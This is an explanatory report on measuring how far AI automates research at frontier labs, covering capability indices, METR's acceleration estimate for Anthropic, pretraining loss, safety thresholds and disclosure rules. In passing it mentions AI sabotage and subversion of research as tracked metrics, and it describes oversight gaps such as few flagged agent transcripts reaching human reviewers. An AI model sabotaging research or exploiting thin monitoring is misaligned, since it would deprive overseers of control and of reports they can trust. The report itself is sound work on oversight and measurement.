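| Share automated | AI 10× as fast | AI 100× as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the first 90% of the work makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast. Automating the last 10% multiplies the speed by another 11. With slower AI, the last few percent matter much less.

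Tadepalli's model also lets people move to the tasks that AI can't do. With unlimited AI labour, research input could then rise at most by a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0 this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law. At 0.5, the ceiling is 100 when AI can do 90% of tasks and 10,000 when it can do 99%. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could stop the rise much earlier. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute, even full automation could only double research input until the company got more chips.

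### What a falling human share would look like

When most work is already automated, published automation shares can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If that work starts at 20% of the total, it falls to 8% after one doubling and about 3% after two. The automated share rises from 80% to 92% to 97%, so its gains get smaller even though the human share shrinks at a constant rate. A company near full automation should publish the human share and plot it on a logarithmic scale. The 60% estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 30% to 73%. It is based on the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, and very long tasks are probably rarer in tests than in research.

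Spending and headcount, which Chan and colleagues suggest tracking, are harder to interpret. The human share of spending can rise or fall as automation advances. Suppose that σ is 0.5 in Tadepalli's formula, and that AI can do 90% of tasks and supplies 100 times as much labour as the staff do. If each kind of labour is paid its marginal product, people receive 55% of the spending on labour. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks, their share falls to 22%. If AI instead becomes four times as efficient at the tasks it already does, their share rises to 83%, because people are now the bottleneck. Research input grows about 1.5-fold in both cases.

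A company should report spending alongside the list of tasks that still need people. If the list shrinks and people's share of spending falls, that would suggest AI is taking over the bottlenecks. If the list stays the same while people's share of spending rises, AI is probably just getting faster at work it already does. Headcount could grow in either case, since a company with more research under way may want more people for the tasks AI can't do.

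Compute records should show the change too. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now. Nobody can work out how much of OpenAI's research budget goes to AI labour unless OpenAI publishes the current share.

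## Measuring the pace of progress and how much of it AI caused

If AI speeds up research, the resulting models should improve faster too. Acceleration, the ratio of the current pace of improvement to an earlier one, measures this directly. To calculate it, evaluators need a score that stays useful over several years of models and a way to test whether that score has started to rise faster. Working out how much of the change AI caused is a separate and harder problem.

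### Many benchmarks on one scale

Single benchmarks fill up too quickly. SWE-bench, for example, can't show how much better the newest models are, because scores are already near the maximum. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's index is the best known. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards also use. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

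score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software looks for the values that best fit all the available scores.

The table shows an invented example in which a is 0.1 for both benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark A (difficulty 130) | Benchmark B (difficulty 150) | Ability |
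|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not tested | 120 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 160 |

The old and new models took different tests, A and B, but the middle model took both. Its two scores show how much harder B is than A, so we can calculate that the new model is 40 points ahead of the old one.

Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the internal and public data overlap little. The two indices probably also measure somewhat different skills. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's.

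An index can also miss the skills that matter most for research. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

### Testing for a change of slope

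To look for acceleration, evaluators plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, t₀:

score = s + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c) / b. If a company's models gained 15 points a year and now gain 29, the acceleration is 1.9.

A single jump can look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models steadily gain 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds another 14. The company gains 29 points that year and 15 the next. Researchers can tell whether the underlying rate of progress has changed only after they see how later models score.

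The result also depends on the units. Index points have no natural size, so evaluators have to assume how task difficulty is distributed. If a different assumption shrank the top of the scale by a third, the 29 points would become 19, and the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.3.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out on November 5, 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

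METR compared the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main fit to AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around the main fit | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range over other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main fit implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, so it gives a better idea of how uncertain the estimate is.

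METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are, which would presumably make the 1.4 misleading instead.

Anthropic also gave METR scores for unreleased models. To put these on the same timeline as public models, METR dated models by when most employees could use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the added scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models make that less likely, but they don't rule out a mixture of a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026),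 a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

Not everyone on the METR team agreed that the pace had doubled. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and models are approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

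METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is part of the case that AI did. Interviews also suggested how AI might have caused it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. METR thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025 but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

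The evidence available to outsiders is fairly thin. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the pace of progress, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

We can do a rough check with Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55. An uplift of 12 would raise the pace by a factor of 12^0.55, or 3.9, which is more than any of METR's estimates. To raise the pace to 1.8 times, AI would need to give researchers an uplift of about 2.9, not far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for coding agents alone. So METR's 80% figure is plausible, but this check relies on the same uncertain productivity figures.

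Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

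METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration seems to come mostly from people using AI to do more. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

### Rival explanations

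Staff and compute were already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace of progress. They can explain an acceleration only if they started to grow faster.

The most serious challenge concerns compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out research compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute. If AI makes researchers k times as productive, Tadepalli reasons, a sensible company will also give them about k times as much compute to test their ideas. With Redwood Research's weights, progress then rises by a factor of

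k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with 20% left for everything else. Tadepalli concedes that extra compute probably gets more expensive as a company uses more of it, which would raise AI's share. For AI's share to return to 80%, the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

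The disagreement is partly about what "caused" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra compute, and METR's 80% could still be right. Tadepalli's 44% is the better guide to what would happen if a regulator capped research compute. METR could narrow the gap between the two estimates by publishing how quickly research compute grew before and after October 2025, if Anthropic allowed it.

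A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, so perhaps the company was just getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

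This explanation fits the public scores well and would explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes other developers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so one would have to explain why the large gains took several more months. The explanation also predicts that the slope will now stay about the same, whereas if better AI is speeding up the research, the slope should keep rising as the models improve.

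Better training data could also contribute to progress. But AI now makes some of that data, such as the thousand practice environments one company employee was generating with AI, so the effect of data is not entirely separate from AI's contribution.

| Explanation | What evidence would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Faster growth from late 2025 | METR saw the records and ruled it out |
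| Research compute | Faster growth in compute for experiments | No public figures; staff call compute a bottleneck |
| Headcount | Hiring above the earlier trend | One researcher thinks it the biggest factor |
| Better data | Old training methods do much better with new data | No public test |
| Late gains from reasoning training | One change of slope per company, at different times | Fits the public index |
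| Tuning to benchmarks | Smaller gains on new tests than on familiar ones | Unclear; METR suspects Anthropic tunes less than others |
| AI assistance | Slope keeps rising as internal models improve | Interviews and mostly redacted data |

A company could separate several of these by rerunning its October 2025 training recipe with today's compute, then adding the new data and the new methods one at a time. It could also record who proposed and implemented each new method.

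### Does Google's report conflict with METR's?

Google's October 2026 report for Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. This finding and METR's conclusion could both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

METR measured how fast scores rose on well-specified tasks, while Google judged its whole research process. Faster components don't necessarily make the whole process faster, as Amdahl's law shows. The companies may also be at different stages. In September, agents submitted only 11.9% of Google's code changes on their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have sped up about a year apart. Google was also assessing itself, whereas METR is an outside evaluator, though it depended on Anthropic for its data.

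AI could have contributed to progress even if a capability index rose in a straight line. Ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI. METR's figure may likewise leave out some of AI's contribution at Anthropic, because part of that contribution would go into keeping up the old pace.

Comparing the companies properly would require putting Gemini and Claude models, including unreleased ones, on the same index and using the same starting date for both.

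### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss provides a measure of progress that doesn't depend on a collection of benchmarks. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, and Σ means adding up over all tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls the measure perplexity, although the published values are its logarithm, which is the loss.

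overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on the same held-out part of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

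The ratio is this large because the earlier pace was so slow, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by only about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break. That is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, so loss barely moved after GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, roughly four years, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is less than three times that.

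The commenter gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research could explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the delayed improvements and use compute it had not yet exploited. This seems to explain the initial break well, but it may explain the latest models less well, since OpenAI staff credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has applied the delayed improvements.

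The measurements may also be slightly off. OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the comparison may not account for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would make the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look smaller than it was. But that wouldn't explain a faster decline in 2026 if the later models all use the newer tokens.

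*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used METR's capability index, MCI, for public models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither MCI nor Epoch AI's index breaks from its trend as OpenAI's loss does. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can write pages of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning training could therefore have kept the indices rising from 2024 while loss stayed flat.

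Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it omits reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could make its models much more capable without any change in loss. Loss is best used alongside a capability index. When the two diverge, the difference can show which stage of training the progress came from.

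### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling of the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. This threshold can detect a dangerous acceleration that begins before AI can do all of the research, which a test for full automation would miss. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at that stage.

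Kwa notes that in April, Anthropic described itself as "well short" of AI doubling the pace of progress. In August, the company's public risk report still put the speedup from AI below that level ("not yet by a factor of 2"). According to Brinsa, a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

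METR therefore considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to it.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch for the company. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a factor of 2 would shrink to 1.67. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, and a baseline without that help might be lower.

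It also depends on whether the total pace has to double or AI alone has to double it. The table shows what the pace would be with only AI's share of the acceleration, which METR puts at 80% and Tadepalli at 44%.

| Total acceleration | AI caused 44% | AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 1.79 | 2.44 |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace must reach 2.25 times the earlier pace for AI's contribution alone to double it. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, doubling the overall pace is enough. Anthropic's April wording, "AI-attributable doubling", suggests the stricter reading, while the policy's condition that AI is plausibly the cause suggests the looser one.

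The policy also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the total acceleration was above 2, not counting uncertainty from the choice of index or baseline. A company could set the alarm to go off when that probability reaches, for example, 25%, instead of waiting for its best estimate to pass 2. With a best estimate of 1.97, "less than 2" is barely better supported than "more than 2", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

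## Putting together a report that outsiders can check

Outsiders know how close Anthropic came to its threshold only because METR read the private version of the company's risk report. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company that wants people to believe its figures should publish enough for them to redo the calculations and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

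### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for companies, governments and researchers to track. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | (1) AI's scores on research tests; (2) AI compared with people and with mixed teams; (3) how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; (4) tests for misaligned behaviour; (5) the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
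| Survey-based | (6) staff views on AI use and productivity; (7) AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | (8) how researchers spend their time; (9) defects in AI's work, and when people found them; (10) real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | (11) headcount and the spread of performance; (12) distribution of compute; (13) capital share of spending; (14) what AI may do without approval |

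Metrics 8 and 11 to 14 are especially useful for measuring the extent of automation because they come from a company's ordinary operations, but each can mislead.

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would monitor their screens and separate ordinary research, such as writing code, from prompting AI and checking its output. Chan and colleagues would count a shift towards working with AI as strong evidence of automation. But time spent with AI can also fall as AI does more. An engineer who spends 15 hours a week checking agents' code may need only five once the agents improve. Staff may also object to the monitoring.

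Headcount should fall if a few researchers with AI can do the work of many, but it may well rise first, because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck. The mix of staff is probably more informative than the total. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Agents doing junior work could explain both findings, but a fast-growing company might want more senior people anyway.

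As agents take over research, the compute they use should grow relative to what the company uses to serve customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven R&D took about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. One week is a short sample, and if a big training run raised total use by half, the 12% would drop to 8% even if the agents used as much compute as before. A company should also state whether it counts only the compute that runs the agents or also the compute used by the experiments they launch.

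Capital share is compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. If a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, its capital share is 60%. The table shows three changes that would raise the share by about the same amount.

| Change | Compute | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $40 million | 60% |
| The price of compute rises by half | $90 million | $40 million | 69% |
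| The laboratory trains a larger model | $100 million | $40 million | 71% |
| Agents replace a quarter of the staff | $70 million | $30 million | 70% |

AI has taken over work only in the last row. A breakdown of compute by use would show this, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining the two metrics.

A permission list sets out which actions, such as changing production code or starting a training run, AI may take without a person's approval. Approval can be a formality, though, and monitoring counts help to show how much people see. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Saying only that "people review the most serious cases" would be true, but it would give little idea of how few transcripts they review.

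### Seven steps

A usable automation figure doesn't require all fourteen metrics. The steps below combine the methods that have held up best, and each would have prevented a known mistake.

1. Fix the unit, the population and the starting date before looking at any results. Different accounts have compared Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output with 2024 and with 2021 to 2024.
2. Freeze a task basket, weighted by the hours people worked before they had AI, and list new kinds of work separately. Otherwise tasks disappear from the list when people stop doing them, as OpenAI's troubleshooting sessions might have.
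3. Have two sets of raters score the basket without seeing each other's answers. One set should have done the work, and the other should come from outside the company. Claude assigned the levels in Anthropic's index, and pairs of staff agreed exactly only 35% of the time.
4. Add agent logs and a small randomised trial. METR's developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If the company also claims that AI found a better method, it should test random search and a well-tuned older method on the same budget, which many papers on architecture search and optimizers failed to do.
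5. Calculate what the savings imply for the whole research process, under several assumptions about compute. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on one kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
6. Compare the implied speedup with the measured pace of progress, using more than one measure. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's pretraining loss might conclude that its research had become seven times as fast.
7. Publish ranges, the data behind them and the reasons why the methods disagree. The argument over AlphaChip has lasted for years partly because Google's best evidence comes from secret chips.

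The invented team of ten, for example, needed 400 hours for a week's work in January 2025 and 210 in March 2026. The team and the outside raters agree that AI leads the coding, which took half of the January 2025 hours. The outside raters also rate watching runs AL4, because engineers mostly approve what the agent suggests. The team rates it AL3, because an engineer chooses which runs to restart. AI therefore leads either 50% or 70% of the basket, and the team should publish both figures and explain the difference.

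The trial then shows that the same work would now take 340 hours without AI, rather than 400, because the team has more experience and better ordinary software than it had in 2025. The uplift from AI is 340 ÷ 210 = 1.6, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 1.9. With about 60 tasks in the trial, the range might be 1.2 to 2.2. With Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55 and compute held fixed, an uplift of 1.6 would make the research 1.6^0.55 = 1.3 times as fast, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5.

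If the team's models are improving 1.8 times as fast as before, AI assistance explains less than half of the increase on the central estimate, and the team should check whether extra compute, hiring or a one-off jump explains the rest. If the models aren't improving any faster, the saved hours may have gone into work of little value, or new ideas may have become harder to find.

Kwa points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other research work is a strict bottleneck. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, because even with instant coding they would have only twice as much time for everything else. An eightfold rise in code output therefore means that the bottleneck isn't strict, that AI also speeds up the other work, or that much of the extra code has little value. A company that reports such a rise should say which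 explanation it believes.

### What three companies have published

No company has published all of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. This is one of the few measures available for all three. All dates in the table are in 2026, and a dash means there seems to be no published figure.

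| Component | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, including DeepMind | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task ratings | AI leads 26% (August) | Sorted agents' tokens by task, without rating the tasks | – | Outside raters |
| Code written by AI | Over 80% of merged code (May) | At least 75% | 75% of new code; agents alone submitted 11.9% of changes (September) | A common unit |
| Agents' success rate | 76% on the most open-ended tasks (May) | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, without help (October) | – | Tasks that people kept for themselves |
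| Uplift | 4×, the median answer of 130 staff (March) | – | – | A randomised trial |
| Pace of progress | About 2×, estimated by METR (October) | Loss falling 7.1× as fast (since February) | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" (October) | One index for all three |
| Compute | 12% for AI-driven R&D (one week in July) | Share for coding agents up 100-fold in six months, level unknown | Agents control an undisclosed part | Regular totals by use |
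| Outside check | METR, for eleven weeks, with heavy redactions | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose text OpenAI had to approve | Self-assessment | Evidence that outsiders can read |

Any ranking of the companies would depend on which row is used. Anthropic is ahead on code and OpenAI on pace, but neither lead means much. Anthropic's pace is calculated from a benchmark index and OpenAI's from pretraining loss, and the success rates cover different kinds of tasks.

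Measurement dates also matter, because Anthropic's AI-led share rose so quickly in 2026 that a company measuring itself three months after a competitor could look far ahead even if it wasn't. For a fair ranking, the companies would have to rate the same basket in the same month, with the same raters.

### High figures and low figures

A company can gain from a high automation figure or from a low one. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so a high share of AI-written code is good advertising. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. But a low estimate of acceleration keeps a company below its own safety threshold, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Individual researchers may also bias the figure by playing down AI's part in an important decision to protect their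 reputations.

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code and also said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. Both claims could be true, but each suited its purpose. Readers can't correct for this by adjusting every figure in the same direction. Anthropic called the eightfold figure an overstatement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the speed of AI progress to argue for slowing the industry down, which gives the company a reason to report a high pace too.

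The best protection against selective reporting is to choose the measures in advance and publish all of them on fixed dates. If a company announced in January that it would report its code share, task ratings, uplift and pace every quarter, readers would notice if one were missing. The company could still skew its task ratings, so someone else has to check those.

### What outside evaluators can see

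Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access.

Giving evaluators access does little for the public if they can't publish what they find. For its assessment of acceleration, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the estimate, but they know roughly what is missing.

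A report without redactions can be less open than a redacted one if it leaves evidence out entirely. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence that it left out, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based only on the evidence presented there. Anyone who saw only the final verdict, that the risk was very low, would not have known how poorly the report supported it.

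Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge how well the evaluators did their work. This outside review is important because evaluators depend on companies for access, and a company could choose the friendliest evaluators.

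Anthropic made the redactions out of concern that the information could speed up competitors. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But much of what outsiders need wouldn't show competitors how to do the same work. For example, Anthropic could publish the growth of its research compute as an index starting at 100, without revealing how many chips it has or what it does with them. It could also release more sensitive figures after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors.

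### What governments can ask for

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described empirical information on the subject as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The law has done little to change this. California's SB 53, which took effect that month, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Neither law seems to require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI.

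Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share. Governments could then publish industry averages. With so few leading companies, an average can hide large differences between them. If two companies progress at 1.2 times their old pace and a third at 3 times, the average is 1.8, and the public would not learn that one company had more than doubled its pace. The government should at least publish the highest value without naming the company.

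*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. It adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Embedded evaluators would be fairly easy to require by law, because an inspector can see whether a company has let them in. A speed limit based on the measured pace of progress would be much harder to write into law. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary so much with the method of analysis that a company and its regulator could use the same data and still disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

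### Figures that trigger nothing

Bodkin and colleagues complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits. The complaint is fair for the automation index, code shares and agent logs. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research next spring, that would not automatically trigger any limits. The complaint is less fair for the pace of progress, because Anthropic has its doubling threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

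Bodkin and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need an automation figure. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. The staff would have to understand the design thoroughly and the results reasonably well, though not why the model behaves as it does. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem. Such audits would address a real problem. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But the audits wouldn't limit speed, because a team can understand everything it does and still work four times as fast as before.

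A limit on a loosely defined metric would be easy to evade. If the limit were 30% of work at AL4, a company at 32% could get below it by rating a few categories more strictly. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, an AI researcher worried that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

It would therefore make sense for the first trigger to lead to closer inspection rather than a pause. For example, if either set of raters put more than half of the basket at AL4, or the upper end of the range for acceleration passed 2, the company would have a month to show outside evaluators the full evidence. A false alarm would take up some staff time, but the company would have less reason to understate its figures than if the same result could lead to a halt in its research.
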